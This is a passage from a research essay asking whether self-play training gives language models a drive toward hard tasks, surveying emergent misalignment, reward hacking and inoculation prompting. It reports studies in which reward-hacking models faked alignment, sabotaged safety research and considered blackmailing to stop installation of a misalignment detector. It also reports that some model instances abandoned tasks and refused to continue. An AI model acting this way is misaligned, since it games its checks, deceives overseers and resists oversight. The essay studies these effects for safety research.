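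A possible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knows from human text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by looking for a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such a character. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

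*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the starting model matters. The internal activity that a test question produced before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards.

If carry-over works this way, the effect of proposer training depends on what kind of character the model associates with writing hard puzzles. In human text, that could be an examiner who writes hard questions for other people, or a young prodigy who sets herself harder and harder problems because she wants to be great. Either could write the puzzles that training rewards, but only the prodigy has a drive to improve. The proposer's prompt sounds more like instructions to an examiner. This is conjecture, because nobody has looked for either character inside a self-play model.

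### Carry-over from reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, while self-play uses reinforcement learning. Work on reward hacking suggests that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to do this on coding tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

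Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the broad misalignment with Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs failed. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, and the prompt contained hints about both tricks. Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each, and by the end the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time.

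Jose and Stastny then tested these models in situations unrelated to passing coding tests. An automated auditor led each model through 101 scenarios. In another test, the model found out that its company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned thoughts, and it could use blackmail to prevent the installation. In a third, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague so that the firm would expand the AI trading programme. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

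The model in these experiments was rewarded only for code, but the way of earning reward that it learned affected its behaviour far outside the training tasks. An advocate of the third premise can fairly say that narrow rewards sometimes have broad effects, and that 24 steps, far fewer than Absolute Zero uses, can be enough.

But hacking a test is strongly associated with cheating and dishonesty, and Jose and Stastny argue that the effect on other behaviour depends on such associations. To check, they trained a model on synthetic documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances. After this model learned to hack, it expressed those stances. By the same reasoning, rewarding a model for setting difficult puzzles would mainly affect behaviour it already associates with setting them. That could include ambition, but the connection is probably weaker than the one between hacking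 a test and dishonesty.

Results on one set of tests may also fail to predict results on another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models across thirteen fine-tuning datasets and warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways. It therefore scores eight behaviours separately and compares each fine-tuned model with a control trained on matched harmless data. Testing for carry-over from self-play needs the same care, since a model that refuses less often could differ greatly from one that looks for harder work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking in small arithmetic puzzles that the model solves in code, and lists whether the hacking spreads beyond code as an open question.

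### When the training prompt requests the behaviour

Betley and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. They trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code to use in a security course. In this context the code does not suggest a malicious author, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training, then leave it out during testing. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions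 without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals.

The method also reduces broad misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training examples, models became much less misaligned in all three settings they tried: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular tastes. The effect depended on the instruction's wording. One that described subtle errors in the model's code worked, but a similar one that only said users often ask for code did not, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters.

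Jose and Stastny found the same effect in reinforcement learning. During training, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with such prompts still learned to hack, but they scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. All the models received hints about hacking tricks, but these hints did not prevent misalignment unless the prompt also said that hacking was acceptable.

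Inoculation does not always work. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) ran a separate replication of the Anthropic work and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's behaviour everywhere. A toy calculation shows how this could apply to a proposer. Suppose a model writes a hard puzzle with probability $p$. It is convenient to work with the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $a$ be the log-odds when nobody asks for difficulty, and let a request in the prompt add $q$. Training raises the probability of a hard puzzle under the role prompt to 99 percent, so the log-odds there rise from $a+q$ to $\ln 99$. If half of that increase reaches other prompts, as in the earlier toy model with $c = 1$, the new log-odds without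 a request are

$$a' = a + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln 99 - (a + q)\big)$$

Let the untrained model write a hard puzzle 10 percent of the time when nobody asks for one. The result depends heavily on the request in the training prompt:

| Request for difficulty during training | Hard puzzles under the role prompt, before training | Hard puzzles without a request, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 77% |
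| Weak | 50% | 53% |
| Strong | 95% | 20% |

When the request for a behaviour is stronger, training has less to add, so less can carry over to other behaviour. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same reward for the same behaviour could leave models with very different habits.

Surprise cannot be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still had to learn to hack. Training changed their behaviour considerably, yet misalignment did not spread. Tan and colleagues also propose a second explanation, that the prompt gives an innocent reason for the behaviour. A model that cheats because its instructions permit cheating is showing obedience, which is already part of its usual character.

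### How far the proposer's prompt protects

Absolute Zero uses prompts that resemble inoculation, though they were not written to prevent carry-over. Each one calls for a challenging puzzle and gives an innocent reason. Under both explanations, the reward should mainly teach the model to write better hard puzzles when asked, and add less to any preference for difficulty in other settings. This is an inference from experiments on other traits, and nobody has compared proposers trained with and without a request for difficulty.

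The comparison is limited because, in the three misalignment settings, models that Tan and colleagues had inoculated against malice kept the narrow habit even without the instruction. The model trained on insecure code, for instance, still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the instruction described broad malice, not the narrow habit. An instruction seems to hold back only the trait it describes, so other traits can still spread.

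The proposer's prompts describe difficulty but not the model's own improvement. If self-play somehow taught the model to pursue improvement, a request for hard puzzles might protect against that no better than the ineffective instruction about writing code. This may not matter much, because the solve-rate reward gives the model little reason to learn such an aim. It would matter more with a reward for measured gains, as in SOAR, because that training might favour the aim.

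The habit of always answering may also carry over, because no prompt in Absolute Zero describes it as specific to the exercise and training rewards it in both roles. That could help explain why the models lost so many refusals under ordinary prompts, while the only published talk of outsmarting people came from a proposer working on a puzzle. Without suitable controls, this explanation remains a guess.

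A prompt can also bring back a suppressed trait. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could make inoculated models broadly misaligned at test time, even though that instruction never appeared in training and doesn't ask for misalignment. They consider this result mysterious. A self-play model might similarly behave normally until a user mentions a quiz or an intelligence test, and then make the work needlessly hard. This behaviour would be more than a role-bound skill, since it wouldn't need the exact role prompt, but it would still depend on a cue and so wouldn't amount to a drive.

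### Vague prompts, long training and self-chosen work

Suppose a developer replaces the proposer's detailed instructions with "write a new program and an input". The reward still favours hard puzzles, so the model learns to write them without being asked to. In the toy calculation, this moves the model from the bottom row of the table to the top. The shorter prompt could produce more carry-over, even though it might seem safer because it doesn't mention outsmarting a test subject.

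Requests that look clear to a person may also fail to bring out the intended trait in a model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) measures how strongly such prompts elicit the trait before training and finds that many fail to do so, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The paper tests ten rewordings of one prompt and settles on an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor", which worked better. It also cites earlier work by Wichers and colleagues in which prompts that elicited a trait more strongly were better at inoculating against it. A model should be less likely to refuse a request for a hard puzzle than a request for bad medical advice, but a small model may be unable to write a hard puzzle however clearly it is asked.

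Training a model to believe that a behaviour is generally acceptable does not seem to be a substitute for requesting the behaviour in the prompt. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, its answers were favourable to hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A self-play model might therefore have a broader tendency even if it calmly describes puzzle-setting in an interview as just its job, so its answers would be poor evidence either way.

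The prompt may be enough to get the untrained model to write puzzles that challenge the untrained solver. But as the solver improves over long training, the proposer must write harder puzzles than the same prompt produced at the start. Absolute Zero's programs grew more complex during training, which suggests that this happened. Each further increase is another chance for training to store some of the lesson in weights that the model also uses for other prompts.

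A preference for difficulty need not grow with every step. The model could become more skilled at recognising what makes programs hard to follow while remaining indifferent to difficulty elsewhere. Longer training also gives it more practice in telling the role prompts from other input. Shao and colleagues did observe a gradual loss of safety over 200 steps, so at least one side effect of self-play builds up over time, though the solver's training may be the cause.

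The protection would be weakest in an agent that chooses its next task as part of its ordinary work. For example, a coding agent might finish one repair and then pick another from a long list. Its developers might reward it for picking tasks that it barely manages to complete, but instruct it only to keep working on the project. The network would then have no special role or request for difficult tasks to tie the behaviour to. The agent would learn to prefer hard tasks in the same setting where people later use it, so the preference could affect its work without any carry-over from puzzle-writing.

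In Absolute Zero, the training program still decides when the model proposes a task, and a long prompt specifies what kind of task to write. But Zhao and colleagues hope to extend the approach to agents and scientific experiments, and they describe a future in which agents learn "what tasks to learn from and how to find them". If developers build such agents without separate prompts for choosing and doing the work, the experiments on inoculation would give much less reason to expect a preference for difficult tasks to stay within the task-setting role.

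## Where the curriculum objective sits when teacher and student are separate models

The fourth premise is that a separate teacher would keep the aim out of the learner. One reason to believe this is that a student that gets no reward for setting tasks gets no practice in looking for hard ones. But a teacher can be "external" to its student in three senses, and it can be external in one sense without being external in the others.

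### Three senses of "external"

The curriculum objective is whatever the task-setter's reward measures. It can be external to the learner in three senses. It is outside the learner's weights if another network receives the updates that serve it. It is outside the learner's influence if nothing the learner does affects which tasks come next. Third, people choose the objective if they decide what the learner should get better at. Writing the reward formula isn't enough to count as choosing in this sense, because engineers do that in every system. A reward for low solve rates leaves open what the learner will learn, while a reward for gains on a set of competition problems does not.

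Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of one model with separate weights, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Nobody picks a target for the Solver. The Challenger's reward depends mainly on how far the Solver's answers to a question agree with one another, which stands in for the solve rate. Together with three systems from earlier sections, R-Zero fills a table in which weights and target vary independently:

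| | Target set by people | Target set by the solver's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | *CompassPlay*'s coding runs, with 32 reference problems | Absolute Zero |
| Separate weights | SOAR, with its stock of hard problems | R-Zero |

A single model can therefore set its own tasks in pursuit of a target that people chose, and a separate teacher can choose tasks based only on its student's results. Some systems use both a human-chosen target and the student's results. In Tool-R0, by Acikgoz and colleagues, a generator writes tool-use tasks for a solver. The user specifies a mix of subject areas, kinds of conversation, numbers of tools and numbers of tool calls, and the training program draws from this mix and puts the result in the generator's prompt. The solver's success rate determines how hard the tasks should be.

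In all four systems in the table, the solver's results affect the task-setter's reward, so the learner can influence the objective. The learner has no such influence when it trains on a finished set of examples written by GPT-4, or in *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), where the teacher improves by competing with a frozen copy of itself, whatever the student is doing. However, that teacher writes reasoning for the student to compete with rather than setting tasks.

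*AutoScaffold* (2026) takes its 12,506 mathematics problems from an existing collection and uses a separate AI teacher to decide how much of a hint the student gets with each. The problems and the teacher are both external to the student, but the teacher's decisions depend on the student's results. When the teacher raised the hint level from 25 to 45 or 50 on problems the student had always failed, the student began solving more than half of them at least some of the time, so the teacher did the same for similar problems later.

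### Frozen teachers

If the teacher's weights are frozen, training updates only the student, so the teacher's tendencies stay as its earlier training left them.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, combine a frozen Teacher with a task-setter that learns. The task-setter, called the Injector, plants bugs in real software for a Student to repair. The Teacher, a different and stronger model, attempts the bugs that the Student doesn't always fix. The Student and Teacher each make four attempts per bug. If the Student fails every time and the Teacher succeeds at least twice, the Student imitates the Teacher's successful repairs. The Student then tries the bugs again and practises by reinforcement learning on those it now fixes sometimes, but less often than the Teacher. The Injector earns a reward of 1 for any valid bug that the Student can use in either of these ways.

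The Injector and the Student start from the same model, but each trains on its own reward, and only the Injector learns to choose tasks. It could develop a tendency to plant bugs that the Teacher fixes and the Student doesn't, which may be harder than the bugs Absolute Zero's formula would favour. In a trial with 63 bugs, the Student failed all four attempts to fix 47 of them. Absolute Zero's formula would give no reward for those 47, but the Teacher fixed nine of them at least twice, which was enough to earn the Injector its reward.

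### Separately trained copies

R-Zero trains its two copies in turns. While the Solver is frozen, the Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Five matching answers give a reward of 1, and eight give 0.4. After five training steps the Challenger is frozen in its turn and writes 8,000 questions. The training program keeps those on which three to seven answers match, and the Solver trains on them for fifteen steps, with a reward for giving the majority answer.

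The Challenger's gradient comes only from the penalties and from how much the Solver's answers to the same question disagree. It could therefore acquire a tendency to write questions that split another model's answers. Ambiguous questions do that as well as hard ones, and Huang and colleagues partly guard against them by discarding questions with very low agreement. The Challenger's prompt asks for problems that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve, so here too the request for difficulty comes from the prompt that assigns the role. The Solver practices answering and gets no reward for the choice of question. Huang and colleagues also tried using one shared model in both roles, but it scored lower and began to decline after the first round.

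Tool-R0 has the same structure. Its generator learns from the format, validity, difficulty and coherence of its tasks, and its solver learns from the accuracy of its tool calls.

This arrangement goes back to Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, who trained small networks called Alice and Bob in simulated worlds. One was a maze with a light switch, a key and a door. Alice sets a task by doing it. She moves around, changes some switches and stops. Bob must then either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

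$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A) \qquad\qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. If Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ is the time that Alice left him. In the maze, where an episode lasts at most 80 steps, Alice earns $70\gamma$ if she defeats Bob with a task that took her 5 steps, and only $40\gamma$ if it took her 20. Her best choice is the simplest task that Bob can't complete. Unlike Absolute Zero's proposer, she can earn reward for a task that the solver never completes, because she has just done it herself.

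Alice, the teacher, and Bob, the student, are networks with the same design but separate parameters, although Sukhbaatar and colleagues call them two versions of the same agent. The published pseudocode updates each with its own reward. Only Bob performs the job that the researchers care about, such as reaching a flag in the maze. Alice could acquire a tendency to look for tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob, while Bob learns to get from one state to another quickly. For simple worlds with finitely many states, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that once neither can gain by changing alone, Bob always takes the shortest route and Alice earns nothing. Alice would then no longer receive the reward that might have given her a drive.

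### A solver that has the teacher's objective

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use three policies, each with its own random starting point. An adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the walls and the goal of a maze. A protagonist, the agent that the researchers want to train, and an antagonist both try to solve it. If $U^A$ and $U^P$ are their scores, the adversary's reward is the regret

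$$\text{Regret} = U^A - U^P$$

In PAIRED, the adversary earns the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. An impossible maze scores zero because both agents fail, and a trivial one scores about zero because both succeed. The method therefore uses the antagonist, a second learner, to check that the mazes are solvable.

The antagonist trains on the same objective as the adversary, although it never places a wall and has its own weights. On paper, then, a solver has the curriculum objective. But it can't affect the protagonist's score, so the only way it can raise regret is to do better in the maze:

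$$\nabla_A\,(U^A - U^P) = \nabla_A\, U^A$$

The antagonist gets the same update as it would from a reward for solving mazes. Likewise, the protagonist can lower regret only by solving more of them. Of the three networks, only the adversary could acquire a tendency to make mazes difficult. The tendency a network acquires depends less on its stated objective than on which of its actions the reward can reinforce.

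### Teachers that earn reward for a student's gain

SOAR's teacher earns reward for its student's measured gains, and the student earns reward for answering the teacher's questions. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) described a general method for rewarding a teacher for its student's improvement before the idea was applied to language models. Its teacher can act by picking sub-tasks or by adjusting the step size of the student's updates. A teacher with a drive to improve its student might therefore have no drive to set tasks of any particular difficulty.

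Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, train tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters on a frozen student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only the tutor receives gradients. It doesn't choose the problem, but it does choose how to help. Tutor and student discuss the problem for up to 22 turns, and then the student attempts a variant of it that they didn't discuss. For this test, the training program hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only its own notes. If its success rate on the variant is $p_{\text{pre}}$ without tutoring and a higher $p_{\text{post}}$ afterwards, the gain is

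$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. The tutor's reward is this gain, reduced if the tutoring is long-winded. If the tutoring contains a false statement or gives away the solution, the tutor gets a penalty instead.

Training changed the tutor's habits in ways the reward did not specify. The trained model asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often. But it lost the habit of making students more independent by gradually withdrawing support, for instance by assigning work to do alone. Each conversation covered a single problem, and the tutor was rewarded for learning within that conversation, while the benefit of withdrawing support would have come later. A short-term reward may likewise keep a proposer from developing a lasting interest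 in its own or another model's improvement.

When Macina and colleagues removed the penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of conversations, and the student gained as much as before. Giving away solutions neither raised nor lowered the tutor's reward, so training didn't remove the habit. For the same reason, a student model that has picked up a preference for difficult tasks from human text may keep it, even if it gets no reward for choosing tasks.

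The tutors' gains from training also carried over to other students, though still within tutoring. Macina and colleagues cut recorded lessons off halfway and had the models write the teacher's next turn. A separate scoring model rated the 4-billion-parameter tutor's turn above the human teacher's 78 percent of the time, up from 30 percent before training.

### Why separation helps

None of the students in these systems is rewarded for choosing a task, so the fourth premise is true if we consider only which gradients update the student.

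Separate models also give developers options that shared weights don't. Developers can test the teacher by itself, replace it halfway through training, or delete it at the end. If one network plays both roles, they can't delete the proposer and keep the solver. Sometimes the student needs only a short list of questions from the teacher. In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues trained their improved students on at most 256 of the teacher's questions, few enough for a person to read in a day.

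A developer can also generate suitable tasks without a teacher network. *Frontier Learning* generates problems with ordinary programs and searches over the programs' parameters for problems that the model sometimes solves. The tasks get harder as the model improves, but no network is rewarded for setting them, so no network can acquire a drive from setting them.

### A drive in the teacher

A separate teacher still receives the updates that might produce a drive toward difficulty, so the third premise applies to it as much as to a shared model. Separation could strengthen the effect. In the toy model of elaborate code, the solver's training limited the weight that both roles used. It would not limit the weights of a separate teacher, so a preference for elaborate code could spread further to the teacher's other behaviour. This is an inference from the toy model, and experimenters would have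 to measure the effect in a real teacher.

A drive toward self-improvement is less likely here, because these teachers aren't rewarded for becoming more able in general. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. It trains a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge that scores answers, and it teaches the Judge to prefer the Solver's answers to the Challenger's because the Challenger gets no training in answering. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains a teacher to continue a student's half-finished solutions, then freezes it for the student to learn from. This teacher became better at continuing the student's work than one with ordinary training, but worse at solving problems from the start. The reward would therefore not have helped a teacher that aimed to improve itself.

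If the developer deletes the teacher, its drive is deleted too, but some developers may keep the teacher. *Allspark* (2026) trains a small teacher by reinforcement learning alongside a frozen partner, then replaces the partner with a stronger student when the system is in use. Teacher and student continue each other's reasoning, and the student writes the final answer. The student never receives a gradient, but every answer may depend on reasoning that the trained teacher wrote. This teacher contributes reasoning, not tasks. If developers connected a trained task-setter to a worker model in the same way, so that the worker did the tasks it chose, users would face an agent with the task-setter's preferences, and it would matter little to them that those preferences were stored in a separate file.

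### How a teacher's traits can reach the student

Solving another model's tasks can leave a solver with habits. In one form of the maze game, Bob has to put everything back as Alice found it. When the light usually starts on, Alice learns to turn it off, and Bob becomes inclined to turn it on. When the light usually starts off, Bob becomes strongly disinclined to touch it, and he then struggles with the researchers' own task, which begins in the dark. His habit carried over to a task Alice had no part in, but it was a habit of dealing with her tasks, and he didn't start setting any himself. By analogy, hard puzzles might teach a solver to check its work at length without making it look for more puzzles.

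Answer keys can pass more of the generator's habits to the solver. Tool-R0's solver earns reward for matching the generator's tool calls, with partial credit for the correct tool, argument names and values. If the generator tended to fill in unnecessary optional arguments, the solver would lose credit for leaving them out. Tool-R0 limits this by filtering for agreement with the key. R-Zero avoids it by taking the answer from a majority vote over the Solver's own responses.

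For some tasks in J-Zero, the Challenger splits the problem into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the answers. Chu and colleagues train the Judge to prefer the combined answer to the Solver's direct one. The Judge's scores then train the Solver, so the Solver may indirectly learn to write as the Challenger does when it combines answers. Other comparisons work against this by training the Judge to reject answers the Challenger wrote alone.

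In distillation, a student learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, so the teacher's habits can pass to it directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, add distillation to self-play for search agents. An examiner writes a question and keeps a record of the searches it used to construct it. A teacher model reads this record, and the student, which can't see it, learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. The teacher's weights $\psi$ are a moving average of the student's weights $\theta$:

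$$\psi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\psi + \tau\,\theta$$

Training the examiner therefore does not directly change the teacher. The examiner can still affect the teacher through the record, but only the student is kept at the end.

A teacher model's traits may also pass to a student through data unrelated to those traits. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes took on the obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model.

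A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that training has moved the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. On some set of prompts, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The inner product of that step with the teacher's own change is

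$$\eta\,\langle J^\top J\Delta,\ \Delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the prompts are about. This isn't guaranteed if the student started from a different model. The calculation also doesn't show that any particular trait will pass to the student or how strong the effect will be.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. If that is right, subliminal learning may pose little risk to systems that train all their weights.

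Even if subliminal learning is robust, it would threaten the fourth premise only when three conditions hold: the task-setter has been trained to set tasks, the student starts from the same model, and the student imitates the task-setter's text. None of the systems described here meets all three. In R-Zero and SOAR, the task-setter and student start as copies, but the student reads the questions as prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it only on its own answers. In SWE-growth, the student imitates a teacher, but that teacher is a different model and has never learned to set tasks. π-Play's teacher starts from the same model as its student but never receives the examiner's updates. A developer could easily meet all three conditions, for example by having a trained Challenger write worked solutions and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on them.

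Merging returns the teacher's training most directly. Suppose self-play changes a proposer's weights by $\Delta_P$ and a solver's by $\Delta_S$, starting from the same $\theta_0$. A developer who averages the two models gets

$$\theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_P + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_S$$

and half of the proposer's change is now in the network that acts. Merging would undo the separation that the fourth premise depends on.

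### The student's part in the curriculum

A student with its own weights still shapes its curriculum, because its progress leads the task-setter to write harder questions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also describes this effect, for a question-writer and a search agent trained from one base model. Huang and colleagues measured it in R-Zero by testing the Solver from the end of the first round on questions from successive rounds, with GPT-4o's answers as the standard. Its accuracy fell from 59 to 53 to 47 percent. The untrained model scored 48, 52.5 and 44 percent on the same questions, so the questions did not become steadily harder for every model.

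A Solver that answers geometry questions inconsistently will get more of them, but this influence is not an incentive, because the Solver gets no reward for changing the curriculum. A Solver that already had an aim and understood the training loop could exploit the feedback by answering inconsistently in subjects it wanted to practise, but it would lose reward each time, so training would push against the strategy.

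Developers could remove the student's influence on the tasks entirely, but the student may then learn less. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried a teacher that moved at random along a hallway, regardless of what the student could do. Its tasks helped the student at the very beginning but later held it back, because random steps rarely took the teacher far and the student was never given a long journey.

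## How a drive could be told from a trained skill by experiment

A drive toward difficulty should show up in what a model chooses when nobody asks for hard work. Researchers have measured such choices in ordinary language models, but no published study seems to have measured them in a model trained through self-play to propose and solve its own tasks. The existing studies provide usable methods and show how a model may choose without that training.

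### What models choose

In the usual design, a model sees two tasks, picks one and has to carry it out. Findings on difficulty differ between models. According to the forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, the AI company Anthropic found a weak preference for easier tasks in Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports a preference for harder tasks. It ran 50 rounds of paired choices over 3,600 tasks, mostly everyday requests, and gave each task an Elo rating, which rises when the model chooses the task and falls when it chooses the other one. Difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness predicted the ratings best, and the link with difficulty was stronger than in any other model tested.

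Hard tasks also tend to be complex and novel, which makes this result difficult to interpret. In Anthropic's set, difficulty correlated with complexity at 0.83 and with novelty at 0.76. If a model's ratings depended on complexity but not on difficulty, and correlated with complexity at 0.5, they would still correlate with difficulty at about 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.42. Anthropic reads the finding as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. For example, Mythos Preview liked inventing musical or ecological systems as much as inventing languages, but it liked a request for a simple vocabulary list far less.

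Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a better design. Each family of tasks varies one property, such as difficulty, and holds the others constant. Mythos 5.1 slightly preferred harder tasks, but it preferred the hardest ones less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, did. A model that simply prefers tasks it can finish might also avoid the hardest tasks.

The model's choices stay similar under most rewordings of the prompt. Anthropic tried several other prompts on Mythos Preview, including one in which other agents would do the leftover tasks and one in which the model didn't have to do the task it picked. The resulting rankings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was the ranking from a prompt that asked which task would be most helpful, which correlated with the model's usual ranking at only 0.48.

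A model's reports about its preferences are weaker evidence. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, assessed Mythos Preview for the same card and found that its reports only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. A model that chooses hard tasks may also still give up on them. Several people who used Mythos Preview inside Anthropic described instances that abandoned a task as too difficult and refused to go on.

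Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, varied tedium instead of difficulty. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between a short version of a job and one twice as long. The job was either tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, or creative, like writing metaphors. Most models leaned further toward the short version when the job was tedious, and this gap tended to be larger in more capable models. Practice is often tedious, so the result suggests a test for a drive to improve. A model with such a drive should choose a dull exercise that fixes a weakness over an entertaining task that teaches it nothing.

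Wang and colleagues also gave the models "free time", with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew fractals and ran cellular automata, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. These activities look more like pastimes than practice. But the sessions lasted ten turns at most, and nothing the models did could change their weights.

### The hours in RSI-Env

Another experiment seems to come closer to measuring a drive for self-improvement. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 30 hours to improve a system made up of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a harness, the program that lets the model use tools. In some runs the system improved itself, and each accepted version took over the next round. In others, one of two stronger OpenAI models improved it from outside. The researchers set four tasks without benchmark feedback. One left the direction of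 improvement open, and the other three each named a broad capability, such as reasoning.

| Improver | Hours used, of 30 | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 24.90–28.95 | 161–454 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.19–1.27 | 205–279 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.91–6.97 | 597–902 |

The comparison can't show that a model works harder when it is improving itself, because different models fill the two roles. The self-improver is always Qwen in a minimal harness, and the outside improver is always an OpenAI model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A difference in speed or working habits would produce the same gap. On the open-ended task, the self-improving system made about 16 tool calls an hour and Astra about 129, so the longer run contained less activity. Two of the four self-improvement runs also produced newly trained weights, while none of the outside improvers' runs did.

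The prompt instructs every improver to raise the abilities of "the live agent" and to end the run if it finds no further justified improvement. So a model that works for 29 hours is following an instruction, and one that stops after an hour may have judged that nothing worthwhile remained. Qu and colleagues also didn't train any of the improvers by proposer and solver self-play.

A fairer version would have the same model do both runs. Qwen would spend one run improving itself and another improving an identical copy that the prompt describes as someone else's system, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do the same. If Qwen spent 27 hours on each system, the time would reflect how it works in general rather than whether it was improving itself.

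### Training versions of one model

To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers would have to start from one model and vary only its training. Five versions, plus the untrained original, would cover the main possibilities:

- a shared-weight model, as in Absolute Zero;
- separate copies for the proposer and the solver;
- a solve-only model;
- a fixed-curriculum model, which solves the tasks recorded from a shared-weight run, in their original order;
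- a shared-weight model whose proposer reward depends on how often an outside model succeeds.

The fixed curriculum separates the effect of practising on the tasks from the effect of being rewarded for proposing them, which earlier experiments left mixed. A model trained on this curriculum practises on the same tasks as the shared-weight model but never receives a proposer update, so any remaining difference between them must come from the proposer's reward changing the weights. The match isn't perfect, because the recorded tasks suited another solver's progress.

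The solve-only model can't train on the recorded tasks, because its own proposals would then have no effect and it would be no different from the fixed-curriculum model. It has to train on tasks it wrote, and researchers can select a set of those with the same mix of task types and solve rates as the recording. The same selection would work for the separate copies.

Compute is harder to match, because a shared-weight model gets two sets of updates per step. Two comparisons would address this problem, one with equal numbers of solver updates and one with equal total compute.

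The outside model in the last version should have different weaknesses from the shared model, such as trouble with text where the shared model struggles with arithmetic. If the two started from the same weights and practised on the same tasks, they would fail at nearly the same puzzles, and the two proposer rewards would be almost identical. The outside model should also keep learning, since a frozen one would let the proposer repeat old puzzles.

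Researchers should train every version that has a rewarded proposer twice, once with a prompt that asks for hard puzzles and once with a prompt that asks only for valid ones. Work on inoculation prompting suggests that the second prompt would allow more carry-over.

### Four tests outside the roles

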